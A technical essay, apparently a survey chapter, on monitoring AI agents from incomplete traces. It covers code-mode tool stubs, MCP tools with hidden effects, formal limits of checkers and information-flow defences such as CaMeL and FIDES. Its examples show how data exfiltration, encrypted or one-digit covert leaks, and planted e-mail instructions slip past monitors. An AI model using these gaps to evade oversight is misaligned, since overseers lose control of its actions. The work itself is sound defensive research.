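Some designs make programs the normal way for an agent to act. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes Python code as its action instead of a structured call. The paper reports success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than with text or structured calls, and up to 30% fewer actions. This seems to make monitoring at the tool call harder, because one call now contains a whole program.

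Designs that Cloudflare and Anthropic published in 2025 recover part of the record by means of stubs. A stub is a small function with a tool's name and arguments. It does none of the tool's work and only passes the request to the harness, then waits for the result. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes the sequence:

1. The developer marks the tools that code may call, and Anthropic's service turns them into Python functions.
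2. The model writes a program. The trace gets one call to the code-execution tool, with the program's text as its argument.
3. When the program calls one of the functions, it pauses. The developer's software receives a tool call with a name and arguments, plus a "caller" field that identifies the program it came from.
4. The developer's software runs the tool and returns the result, which goes to the program and not to the model.
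5. The program continues until its next tool call or its end. Only its final output reaches the model.

In Anthropic's example, a program finds which members of a team exceeded their travel budget. It fetches the expenses of 20 people, more than 2,000 items, and gives the model only the names of the two or three who went over the limit. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use (the amount of text the model processes) by 37%. A trace of the inner calls would show each request for expenses and its result.

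It would not show the additions and comparisons in between, but they can be recovered here because the trace has the program's text and the result of every inner call. An investigator could rerun the program on the recorded results and check its output, as long as the program uses no other input, such as the time or random numbers. This would not be possible if the trace contained only the name report.py.

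The report example might take this form:

```
table = read_file("sales.csv")
summary = summarise(table)
upload("reports.example.com", summary)
```

If "read_file" and "upload" are stubs, the monitor can check the file name before the read and the outgoing text before the upload, and it can stop the upload while the program is running. The trace would then contain the same reads and uploads as if the agent had called the tools directly. But the link between a read and an upload exists only in the program, so a checker has to analyse the program or assume that the upload depends on everything read before it. The order of inner calls is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a program can issue several at once, as Anthropic's example does.

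Stubs return calls to the trace only if the code has no other way to act. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe how Cloudflare ensures this. Its software converts the connected MCP tools into a TypeScript programming interface and gives the model a single tool for running code. The code runs in an isolated environment without internet access, where ordinary network functions return errors. It can reach the outside only through the stubs, which call the agent's harness, and the harness forwards each call to the right MCP server. If the same program ran in an ordinary shell on the user's machine, it could open files and connections directly and would again be an opaque script.

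The harness also keeps the access keys for the MCP servers and adds them to requests itself, so the model cannot write code that leaks those keys. Varda and Pai conclude more broadly that the model cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys, but if a tool returns the contents of keys.env as data, the program can pass them to another tool like any other text.

These designs change which collector is useful. With Code Mode, a proxy on the model's API gets the program and its printed output but none of the inner calls, because those travel between the isolated environment, the harness and the MCP servers. To record the inner calls, a collector has to be where the harness dispatches them. Anthropic also describes how the MCP client can replace e-mail addresses and names with placeholders before the model receives them, then restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool.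 A collector at the client's outgoing calls would therefore record the real values where one next to the model would record placeholders.

### Tools that do more than they declare

Each inner call still runs a tool, which is itself a program. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns the forecast as described but also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. These extra actions need not be malicious, but the trace would contain only the city and the forecast.

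The study compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. These include any difference between the described and actual function, as well as effects that the description leaves out. Most were descriptions that listed functions the tool didn't have, which hinders the agent but poses little threat to a monitor. The share of tools with undeclared effects is therefore smaller than 9.93%. A language model made the comparisons, using one prompt to look for agreement, another to look for inconsistency and a third to settle conflicts, so the figure also includes some errors of judgement.

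Running the tools gives more direct evidence. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried to start the servers in 100 popular MCP repositories and succeeded with 35. Most of the failures came from building or starting the software. They then made further calls to the tools in 33 of these repositories, avoiding tools that seemed likely to change or delete things. Five repositories showed network activity that their tools' descriptions suggested. Four showed network activity that the descriptions did not suggest, including one with a desktop configuration tool that tried to reach an outside host. Some of the four may reflect mistakes in classifying the descriptions. Another 14 declared network functions that the test never triggered, which indicates that a few calls can leave much unexplored.

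Tan and colleagues also placed unique marker values in files, settings and arguments, and searched the tools' output for them. They found markers in the output of 12 of the 33 repositories. A marker in the output shows that data moved there from its source in that run, though several cases were probably harmless, such as an error message that repeats the user's input. They stress that data may have moved even when no marker appears, because a tool may encrypt or summarise the data.

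A tool built to leak data can also follow every rule about destinations. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a text-recognition tool with a valid publisher's signature. In one session, the tool receives a confidential salary sheet and later an invoice, which it is allowed to send to an approved recognition service. It recognises the text correctly, but it keeps the salary sheet and adds it to the request for the invoice. The signature proves who published the code, but not what the code does. Both entries look normal at the tool call.

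Aun and colleagues tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a system from Meta that can restrict the files and hosts available to a tool from within the operating system's kernel. The leak succeeded in all three trials under each of seven configurations, although the system blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host when the kernel controls were on. Across 91 variants of the attack, a list of permitted hosts stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that used an approved one. MCPGuard restricts where a process may send data and is not presented as controlling which data it sends, so this result does not indicate a bug.

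Aun and colleagues' own defence limits the data a tool receives instead of examining the tool. For each call, it starts fresh copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data, and each copy gets only the items that its destination may receive. Any hidden code still runs but has no forbidden data to send. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on correct labels for every item and on a sound kernel and message broker, and it does not cover information carried by timing.

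This approach would run report.py with an empty keys.env, because the approved host is not allowed to receive the keys. Versions B and D would then have no key to send. Version C, which complies with the policy, would not find its setting.

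## What a policy checker can guarantee from an incomplete trace

Running report.py with an empty keys.env changes what the script can do, while a policy checker only judges the script by its trace. In the report example, a script that complies with the policy and one that sends out the keys produce the same trace of tool calls, so no checker can judge both correctly from that trace. The same reasoning gives a general test of whether a collector records enough for a given policy, and shows what an operator has to give up if it doesn't.

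### Runs, traces and exact checkers

Let E be the set of all possible runs on the machine. A run includes everything the agent and its programs do, recorded or not. Let P be the subset of runs in E that comply with the policy. The observation map, obs, gives the trace obs(e) that the collector records for each run e. A checker takes a trace and returns allow or block. It is exact if it allows every run in P and blocks every other run in E.

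An exact checker exists if and only if no compliant run shares a trace with a violating run. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that run e complies, run v violates, and obs(e) = obs(v).
2. The checker gets the same input for both runs, so it returns the same verdict for both.
3. If it allows them, it misses v. If it blocks them, it wrongly blocks e. Either way, it is not exact.
4. Now suppose that no such pair exists. Then the runs behind any one trace either all comply or all violate, and a checker that allows exactly the traces with compliant runs behind them is exact.

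The result holds whether the checker is a list of rules, a language model or a human reviewer. Anything else the checker receives, such as the text of the script, counts as part of the trace. The proof assumes that the same run always produces the same trace, so if a collector sometimes drops events at random, the dropped events have to count as part of the run. The proof also assumes that each run complies with or violates the policy on its own, so it does not cover hyperproperties, which include some policies about information and compare several runs.

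*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) uses the same condition for agents that test the security of websites. It calls a policy observable if any two sequences of events that look alike to the monitor either both comply with the policy or both violate it. In the paper's main example, a client allows an agent to send GET and HEAD requests, which ask a web server for information, but not POST requests, which submit data to it. Web traffic is normally encrypted with a protocol called TLS, so a monitor in the operating system's kernel can record a request's destination but not whether it is a GET or a POST. A permitted GET and a forbidden POST to the same server therefore produce the same trace, and no exact checker exists at that level. An exact checker does exist if the monitor is in a web proxy or at a point in the software before encryption,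 where it can read the request type.

The condition also applies to information about how recorded events relate to one another. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* gives the example of an agent that buys a laptop for a school, returns to a saved state from before the school approved the purchase, and calls the approval tool again. The repeated call may refer to the approval the school already gave or request a new one. A record can contain every call and authorization and still lack the links between them. The paper constructs two records that are identical except for these links but require opposite verdicts.

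The paper divides the record into four parts: the workflow with its required results, the links between calls and actions, earlier authorizations and progress, and the rules in force for calls that overlap a change. It proves that a checker can't be exact if it loses any one of these parts entirely. The proof doesn't show that every field within a part is necessary.

### The least restrictive checker that misses nothing

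When compliant and violating runs share traces, the operator has to accept some errors. To avoid missing any violation, the operator can reject every trace that a violating run in E could have produced.

This rule misses no violations, because it blocks every trace that a violating run can produce. It is also the least restrictive rule that misses none. Every trace it blocks can come from a violating run, so a checker that allowed any of those traces would let a violation through.

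Security researchers call this reasoning over-approximation because the checker treats everything that might have happened as if it had. The table applies the rule to the four versions of report.py. Versions A and C comply, but B sends out the key unchanged and D sends it out in a transformed form.

| What the collector records | Versions that share a trace | Versions the rule allows | Compliant versions it blocks |
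|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A, B, C and D | none | A and C |
| System calls with file paths and hosts | B, C and D | A | C |
| The same, plus decrypted payloads | none | A and C | none |

If the trace records only tool calls, a checker must block report.py every time to avoid missing a violation. If the trace also records paths and hosts, the checker can allow version A, but it can't block B and D without also blocking C. If the collector also records the payload (the content the script sends), each version produces a different trace. An exact checker is then possible in principle, but it has to recognise the transformed key in D.

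The second row depends on what the collector records. For example, if it also recorded the number of bytes sent, B might stand out because its upload is larger than the summary alone. Finding out how often over-approximation blocks ordinary work takes experiments, such as those in which Sistla and colleagues measured Tether's false positives.

The choice of E matters as much as the choice of collector. If the designer leaves out runs that can happen, such as those in which the script passes data to a service that is already running, the guarantee doesn't cover them. If E includes every imaginable run, almost every trace will be consistent with some run that violates the policy, so the rule will block almost everything.

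An operator who can't get a better trace may still be able to get a stronger guarantee, because enforcing a restriction is a legitimate way to make E smaller. If keys.env is empty, for example, none of the four versions can violate the policy, so the existing trace of tool calls is enough to allow report.py. Blocking the script's network access and giving it a single recorded upload function would also help, because this removes every run in which data leaves by another route.

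David and colleagues instead write the policy only in terms of what the monitor records. Their contracts list the permitted targets, the permitted and forbidden effects, limits on resources and the places that may receive each kind of data. The monitor checks each new event against these clauses and the events before it. Because compliance depends only on recorded fields, the correct verdict is always the same for two sequences that produce the same record. Each check also takes little compute, since the monitor can keep running totals for the limits.

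The guarantee then concerns the contract, which may be weaker than what the operator intended. In this system, a disclosure counts only if the tool or the software that extracts events declares it, and the event doesn't include the bytes sent. A report.py that declares "summary" and sends the keys with it would satisfy the contract if the rest of the event was permitted. David and colleagues explicitly exclude such payloads from their guarantee.

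### Missing information and unreadable information

A checker can fail on version D either because the trace lacks the information needed to tell D from a compliant run, or because the trace contains that information in a form that no practical program can interpret.

Suppose D encrypts the key with a standard cipher and sends the result after the summary. If E contains only the four versions in the table, no information is missing. The checker also has the contents of keys.env, so with unlimited time it could try every possible encryption key until one turned the extra bytes back into the secret. For a modern cipher, that search is far beyond any real computer.

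A fifth version of the script reads keys.env only to check a setting and sends the summary with a random run number. This version complies, but its run number could consist of exactly the bytes that D sends, and the two runs would then share a trace. This coincidence is very unlikely, so it hardly affects error rates, but its possibility rules out a checker that is never wrong. To tell the two runs apart with certainty, the operator would need to know how the script produced the bytes, which the payload doesn't show.

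Better analysis may help if the information is in the trace but unreadable. If the information is missing, a more capable model reading the same trace won't help, so the operator needs another collector or a tighter restriction on the script.

Limiting what the script can send may be even easier. For example, the operator could require the upload to contain only a list of regions and totals in a fixed order and format. The checker could compute the totals from sales.csv itself and block any upload that differs from its own result, so it would no longer have to recognise a disguised key. Version C would pass, and D would fail because of the extra bytes, whatever they mean. However, every legitimate change to the summary's format would also require a change to the checker.

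### A lower bound on the error rates

Most operators would accept a few errors if the checker allowed useful work. The condition for exact checkers doesn't capture this tradeoff, because it treats a shared trace that occurs once in a million runs the same as one that occurs in every run. The statistical version of the condition accounts for how often each trace occurs.

Let S be the set of traces that a checker blocks. Write p(S) for the share of compliant runs whose traces are in S, and q(S) for the share of violating runs whose traces are in S. The false-positive rate is p(S), and the miss rate is 1 − q(S). Adding them gives:

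```
miss rate + false-positive rate = 1 − (q(S) − p(S))
```

The total variation distance between the two distributions of traces is the largest value that q(S) − p(S) can take for any set S. It is 0 if compliant and violating runs produce every trace equally often, and 1 if they never share a trace. It follows that:

```
miss rate + false-positive rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance
```

A checker reaches this bound if it blocks exactly the traces that are more common among violating runs than among compliant ones. Random choices don't help, because a randomized checker is an average of deterministic checkers, and the bound holds for each of those.

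Suppose 30% of violating runs produce the same traces as compliant runs, in the same proportions, and the other 70% produce traces that compliant runs never do. The total variation distance is then 0.7, so the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to at least 0.3. A checker that blocks only the traces that only violating runs produce reaches this minimum, with a miss rate of 30% and no false positives.

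Catching more of the remaining violations would require blocking many compliant runs. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs violate the policy, and 3 of those 10 look compliant. To catch half of the 3 on average, the checker would have to block half of all compliant runs, or about 5,000, because it can't distinguish them from the 3 violations by their traces. The sum of the two rates would rise to 0.65. An operator shouldn't simply minimise this sum, because it counts both rates equally even though compliant runs are usually much more common than violations.

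The phrase "in the same proportions" is essential. If the 30% all produced a single trace that only 1% of compliant runs produce, the checker could block that trace, miss no violations, and have a false-positive rate of 1%. So the checker's error rates depend on how often compliant runs produce the same traces as violations, not just on whether they ever do.

The bound can be used in reverse, to estimate how much information a trace contains. Anthropic's figures for the two-stage classifier in Claude Code are a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, which add up to 0.174. If the two test sets were representative, the total variation distance between the classifier's inputs for harmless and dangerous actions was at least about 0.83. This figure is rough because the sample of dangerous actions was small, and it doesn't distinguish errors caused by missing information from errors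 caused by poor judgement.

All these figures depend on which violations occur. An attacker who knows what the collector records can choose violations that resemble common compliant runs, which reduces the distance. A low error rate on a fixed test set therefore doesn't bound the error rate against an attacker who adapts. The rule that allows a trace only when every run that could have produced it complies doesn't have this weakness, as long as E contains every possible run.

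### Deciding while the run continues

So far the checker has received a complete trace. A reference monitor has to decide during the run, before each operation takes effect, and it doesn't know what will happen next. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only stop the program. The policy has to meet three conditions:

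- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the beginning of a run already violates the policy, no continuation can make the run compliant. The monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it, since the program might end first.
- Every violating run violates the policy after some finite number of steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to stop it.

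Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, they require that a specified bad thing never happens, as in "never upload after opening keys.env". "The agent eventually notifies its operator" is not a safety property, because the agent could still send the notification no matter how long it has stayed silent.

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, the events that may come next and the state that each one leads to. If an event has no permitted transition, the monitor stops the program before the event happens. Schneider's main example prohibits sending any message after reading a file. A version for the report example needs two states:

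```
clean:   opening keys.env      -> exposed
         any other event       -> clean
exposed: an upload             -> no transition, stop the program
         any other event       -> exposed
```

If the events are system calls, the automaton lets version A finish. B, C and D enter the "exposed" state when they open keys.env, and the monitor stops them at the upload if they opened the file first. This is the second row of the table again, but the monitor now decides in time to prevent the leak. It blocks C because the automaton's policy is stricter than the operator's, which forbids sending the keys but allows sending other data after opening the file. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, and that monitors meant to prevent information flow work this way. He also points out the extreme case, a policy so strict that no run satisfies it.

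If the events are tool calls, the same automaton never leaves the "clean" state. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a monitor whose rules refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls instead of system calls. Its rules can use information that system calls lack, such as which approvals led to an action. But no event at this level represents report.py opening a file.

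Schneider's result is a necessary condition: if a policy isn't a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce it. He doesn't claim that a monitor can enforce every safety property. Enforcement also needs several practical conditions:

- The automaton's state has to fit in memory.
- The monitor must be able to stop the program.
- The program must not be able to alter the automaton or its state.
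- The automaton's input must be correct and complete.

Schneider considers complete mediation one way to meet the condition on input. Complete mediation also requires the definition of an event to cover every way of performing it. For the rule about sending, someone has to find every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) handles this with a versioned inventory of the routes to protected operations and a check that every listed route passes through the monitor. The paper presents the result as evidence about declared routes and doesn't claim that inspecting source code can find every possible effect on the machine.

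A formal proof about a policy also covers only recorded events. Sistla and colleagues let users ask whether Tether's policy satisfies a stated invariant, such as that secret data never reaches the agent's context. The benchmark policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, so a person reading it could easily overlook an interaction between them. A language model tries to write a proof by induction in Lean, showing that the invariant holds for the empty trace and that, if it holds after some sequence of events, it still holds after any event the policy permits next. Lean checks the proof, so an error by the language model can't produce a false guarantee, and the result covers traces of any length. However, if the collector misses a read, the secret may leak even though the proof is valid.

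David and colleagues connect these two requirements in a theorem about monitors that can allow or block each event but can't insert, delay or reorder events. Such a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is observable and every violation appears in some finite beginning of a run. Enforcing a policy here means blocking every violation and leaving every compliant run unchanged. The theorem is conditional because the designer still has to prove both directions of "exactly when" for the monitor in question. Enforceability implies observability by the argument about shared traces. For the other direction, the designer has to build the monitor and show that it works.

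### Treating every later call as suspect

Over-approximation can also cover uncertainty about the model itself. A monitor usually can't determine whether a model that has just read an e-mail is still following the user's task or is now obeying an instruction planted in the e-mail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies a rule that applies in either case. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call.

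Dongol proves that this rule, called a fence, makes an agent "relatively secure" compared with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. If an attacker can distinguish two values of the user's private data by watching the real agent, the attacker could also distinguish them by watching the reference agent, perhaps with a different e-mail. An assistant that is supposed to tell anyone who asks when its user is free is therefore still relatively secure, even though it discloses private data.

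The theorem assumes that a trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes. It also assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, that when the model obeys these instructions doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof covers finite runs, and extending it to infinite runs requires a further fairness condition.

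The monitor must also act early enough. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an untrusted e-mail, then reads a secret, and then loses its tool for sending messages. An instruction planted in the e-mail can make the agent send the secret before it loses the tool. Removing the tool between the two reads doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session. To rule out the leak, the monitor must remove the tool before the e-mail arrives.

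The fence still lets the agent show its user a summary, but makes it impossible to reply to the e-mail. Relative security doesn't reflect this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tool. As Dongol notes, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure in this sense, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still finish its task.

### Monitors that can hold or insert actions

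Ligatti and others, whose definition of enforcement David and colleagues adopt, studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. One of these, the edit automaton, can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on the program's behalf, so it can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties.

Suppose that every upload must have a matching entry in an audit log, and that the script writes the entry just after the upload. A run that ends between the two steps violates the policy, but a run that continues may comply. If a monitor can only stop the script, it must either allow the upload and risk that the script never writes the entry, or stop the script and possibly block a run that would have complied. An edit automaton can instead hold back the upload until the script writes the log entry, then release both, so that no upload happens without an entry.

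This works only if the monitor can hold the action without disrupting the program. A script that waits for the server's confirmation before it writes the log entry would wait forever. The monitor also has to release the two actions as a unit, since a crash between them would leave the violation the monitor was supposed to prevent. Being able to edit actions gives the automaton no additional information. If versions B and C produce the same events, an edit automaton has to treat them alike, although it could replace the upload in both cases with one that contains only a summary it computed itself.

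### Events that a monitor cannot stop

Schneider recognised that some safety properties are unenforceable because a monitor can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by distinguishing events the monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

Their two example policies look similar, but a monitor can enforce only the first. It forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can block logins until the three time units have passed. The second policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If no delivery arrives in time, a clock tick completes the violation, and a monitor that can only stop the system can't prevent that tick.

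The general result gives exact conditions. Basin and colleagues fix a set of possible traces and assume that a program can decide whether a finite trace belongs to it. A policy is then enforceable if and only if it meets these requirements:

- Every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, and that beginning does not end with an event that the monitor can only observe.
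- A program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some compliant trace.
- The empty trace complies, so the system isn't in violation before it starts.

A developer's software can usually record, but not stop, a call to a tool that the model's provider runs. It can still enforce "no upload after such a call" by blocking the upload. It can't enforce exactly "no such call after the agent has read a secret", so it would need a stricter rule, such as refusing to let the agent read the secret while the provider's tool is available.

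The same applies if a monitor records uploads only after they happen but can stop a script from opening files. To prevent the leak in the report example, it has to refuse access to keys.env. Version A would still work, but version C would fail earlier than it does under the security automaton.

Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether a policy is enforceable if a finite-state automaton describes the policy. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are probably impractical to solve. If the automaton also has an unbounded stack, no program can decide enforceability for every policy.

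### Events that a monitor cannot see

Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor observes every event in the policy. Control theorists had already studied the case where it doesn't. In 1988 Feng Lin and Murray Wonham considered a supervisor that watches a system such as a factory line. The supervisor receives only some of the events and can disable only some of them. The designer specifies a set K of permitted event sequences. K is not empty, every sequence in it can occur in the system, and it contains the beginnings of all its members. A supervisor that allows exactly the sequences in K exists if and only if K has two properties:

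- K is controllable. If a permitted sequence can continue with an event that the supervisor can't disable, the longer sequence is also permitted.
- K is observable. Suppose that two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, and that an event which it can disable is possible after both. Then K permits the event after both or after neither.

The second property, observability, requires the condition on shared traces to hold whenever the supervisor has a decision to make. In the report example, suppose the policy forbids an upload after the script opens keys.env, and the monitor receives uploads but not file openings. The monitor can't distinguish a script that has opened the file from one that hasn't, but the policy allows only the second to upload. The policy is therefore not observable, and no supervisor can enforce it exactly.

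The operator can then look for the least restrictive safe supervisor, but there may not be a unique one. Suppose the operator can make keys.env unreadable even though no collector records attempts to open it. The monitor can keep the file unreadable and allow uploads, which suits version A, or leave it readable and forbid uploads, which suits a script that needs a setting from the file but sends nothing. Each choice permits some runs that the other blocks, and permitting both sets would allow the leak. The operator has to decide which kind of work matters more. This problem doesn't arise with complete traces, because the checker can judge each one independently.

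*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* proves that the choice does have a single best answer in its setting. Whenever a change to a run can be made safe, there is a largest set of safe continuations, which contains all the others. But the paper's runtime checks every tool call and keeps a record with all four necessary parts, so it doesn't have to infer hidden calls. The theorem also covers only the authorization of tool calls, not what a script does after an authorized call.

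### Audits that can return "unknown"

A live monitor eventually has to allow or block an operation, but an auditor reviewing a finished run can also answer "unknown". The auditor can report compliance or a violation only if every run that could have produced the trace would get the same verdict. If some of those runs comply with the policy and others violate it, "unknown" is the only verdict the trace supports. From a trace that records paths and hosts, the auditor can clear version A but has to answer "unknown" for B, C and D.

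In 2011 Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Anupam Datta published an algorithm for auditing incomplete logs. The log marks each basic fact as true, false or unknown. The algorithm evaluates as much of the policy as the log permits and returns a residual policy containing only the parts that remain open. Garg, Jia and Datta proved that for any later extension of the log, the original policy holds if and only if the residual policy does. The result assumes that extensions fill in unknown facts without changing recorded ones. The policy's logic must also restrict statements about "all messages" or "all people" so that the log always narrows them to a finite number of cases.

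For version C, the residual policy would be that the upload contained nothing from keys.env. This is more useful than a bare "unknown" because the auditor then knows what evidence to look for. If the host kept a copy of what it received, the auditor could examine that copy without rechecking the rest of the policy.

An auditor can lose this advantage by treating a missing record as proof that nothing happened. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language that treats a statement as false if it can't be derived from the recorded facts. This is sound if the record is complete. But a rule might allow an upload unless the record contains a read of keys.env. If the collector never records the script's reads, that rule will allow the upload for every version of report.py, including any that read keys.env.

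Test data can have the same gap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks policies about sequences of actions by replaying recorded runs, including 36,700 from AgentDojo and 483 attack chains from another benchmark, STAC. Replaying lets researchers compare several policies on identical behaviour without running a model again. The paper concludes that enforcing rules that depend on a run's history requires reliable records of where data came from. For example, if a rule says an e-mail address must come from the user and the recording lacks the address's origin, a checker can't tell whether the run followed the rule. If researchers count such a run as compliant, their miss rate will look lower than it is.

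When a live monitor returns "unknown", the operator has to choose what happens next. Blocking the operation preserves the guarantee but causes false positives, while allowing it with an alert avoids them but gives up the guarantee. The operator can also have the monitor refer the decision to a person or, as Kairos does, defer it. Deferring helps only if new evidence can arrive while the operation is on hold, and referring it to a person helps only if they can find out something that isn't in the trace.

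## Data flow and intent that a trace does not show

For some policies, even a complete record of a single run cannot show whether the program complied, so holding an operation back for more evidence does not help. Suppose report.py adds a one-digit format code to its upload. In one version the code is always 7, while in another it is the last digit of the key in keys.env, which currently happens to be 7. Both versions open keys.env and send the same bytes to the approved host, so a collector that records every file, connection and payload gets the same trace from each. The second version leaks part of the key, but this would show only in a run where the key ended in a different digit.

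### Labels on a lattice

Information-flow control deals with this problem by tracking how a program derives its data. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything derived from it gets a label that is at least as restrictive. In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging the labels in a lattice. The lattice's order determines where data with a given label may flow. Any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels.

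Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. If an analyst, a manager and the approved host may read sales.csv, and the analyst and an administrator may read keys.env, then the join for anything derived from both files is the intersection of the two lists:

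```
{analyst, manager, approved host} ∩ {analyst, administrator} = {analyst}
```

The approved host is no longer on the list, so the monitor blocks the upload. For integrity, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, the program copies labelled data or computes something from it, as version B does when it puts the keys in the upload. In an implicit flow, the data decides which instructions run:

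```
flag = False
if key starts with "A":
    flag = True
upload(flag)
```

No line copies any part of the key, yet the upload reveals to the host whether the key starts with "A". The usual correction is to treat everything assigned inside a branch as derived from the branch's condition. Under this rule, if the key starts with "A", the third line makes the flag secret and the monitor blocks the upload. If the key starts with another letter, the third line never runs and the flag keeps its public label, so the upload goes through and reveals that the key does not start with "A".

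A monitor that follows only executed instructions can't label an assignment that never happens. It could either analyse the program's text to find every variable that the skipped branch might have changed, or stop the program whenever a public variable is about to change under a secret condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) takes the second approach in a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked security theorems. Stopping the program still leaks a little, because the host gets an upload for some keys and none for others. Such guarantees are termination-insensitive, meaning that a secret can affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else.

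### Noninterference

Noninterference requires that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe. If two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, the observer must get the same outputs from both. A language model's answers may vary by chance, so for agents the requirement compares the probabilities of outputs. Garby and colleagues prove that for every program in their language, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most the average chance that the program doesn't finish.

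In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave the name hyperproperties to requirements like this one. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it judges all of a program's runs together. A checker that receives one trace at a time can't enforce noninterference exactly, as the format code shows:

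1. A program that reads the key and always sends 7 satisfies noninterference. An exact checker must therefore allow all its runs, whatever the key is. The same goes for programs that always send 0, 1 or any other digit.
2. A program that sends the key's last digit produces, in each run, the same trace as one of these harmless programs with the same key.
3. The checker therefore allows every run of the leaking program, although the program violates noninterference.

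A checker that has the script's text can work out what the script would do with another key. This is static analysis again, and Rice's theorem limits what it can determine. A language model has parameters instead of a comparable text to analyse.

A monitor that checks single traces can still guarantee noninterference by enforcing a stricter condition. Costa and colleagues estimate that for agents this would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after any tool call that might read a secret. They settle for a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows, so an outsider who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from the agent's decisions.

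### Many sources in one context

In an ordinary program, an interpreter can track which variables each result was computed from. A language model, however, receives the user's request, e-mails, web pages and tool results as one text, and any part of that text may influence any word the model writes. To guarantee that it misses no data flow, a checker has to give everything the model writes the join of all the labels in its context, so after one untrusted e-mail, every later tool call is labelled untrusted.

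Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With this labelling and a policy that allowed consequential actions only in a trusted context, an ordinary agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack tasks. The rate on travel tasks did not fall, because the policy allowed most of their tools to run in an untrusted context.

The alternative is to estimate which sources mattered. One method looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. Kairos more simply searches a call's arguments for values from earlier results, though this would miss paraphrased values. *APPA* (2026), a system that helps agents recover when labels block them, keeps the strictly conservative rule and changes other parts of the monitor.

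### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, avoids much of the mixing by using two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a Python program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an e-mail, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools and stores its answer in a variable, so the planning model never reads the e-mail. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds rules about the order of events to CaMeL, explains that each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which the interpreter checks against a policy before each tool call.

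An instruction planted in the e-mail therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still make the quarantined model return a false answer or determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. If a tool's result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them.

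Some tasks require the model to get information from the hidden text. For example, a user may ask the agent to read three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES's design lets the model query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that. A policy can allow actions based on this answer because an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit. A second query then puts the date and participants into another variable, which the model passes to the calendar without reading. The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict answers this way because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

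Neither design shows data flow inside an opaque script. FIDES labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on everything the tool may have read, which for a shell command could be every file the account can open. In the report example, this label comes too late because report.py uploads before the call returns. Checking the call's argument beforehand does not help, because it is a harmless file name. The operator could declare in advance that the call may read keys.env and send data to the host, but the policy would then block all four versions.

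### The cost in completed tasks

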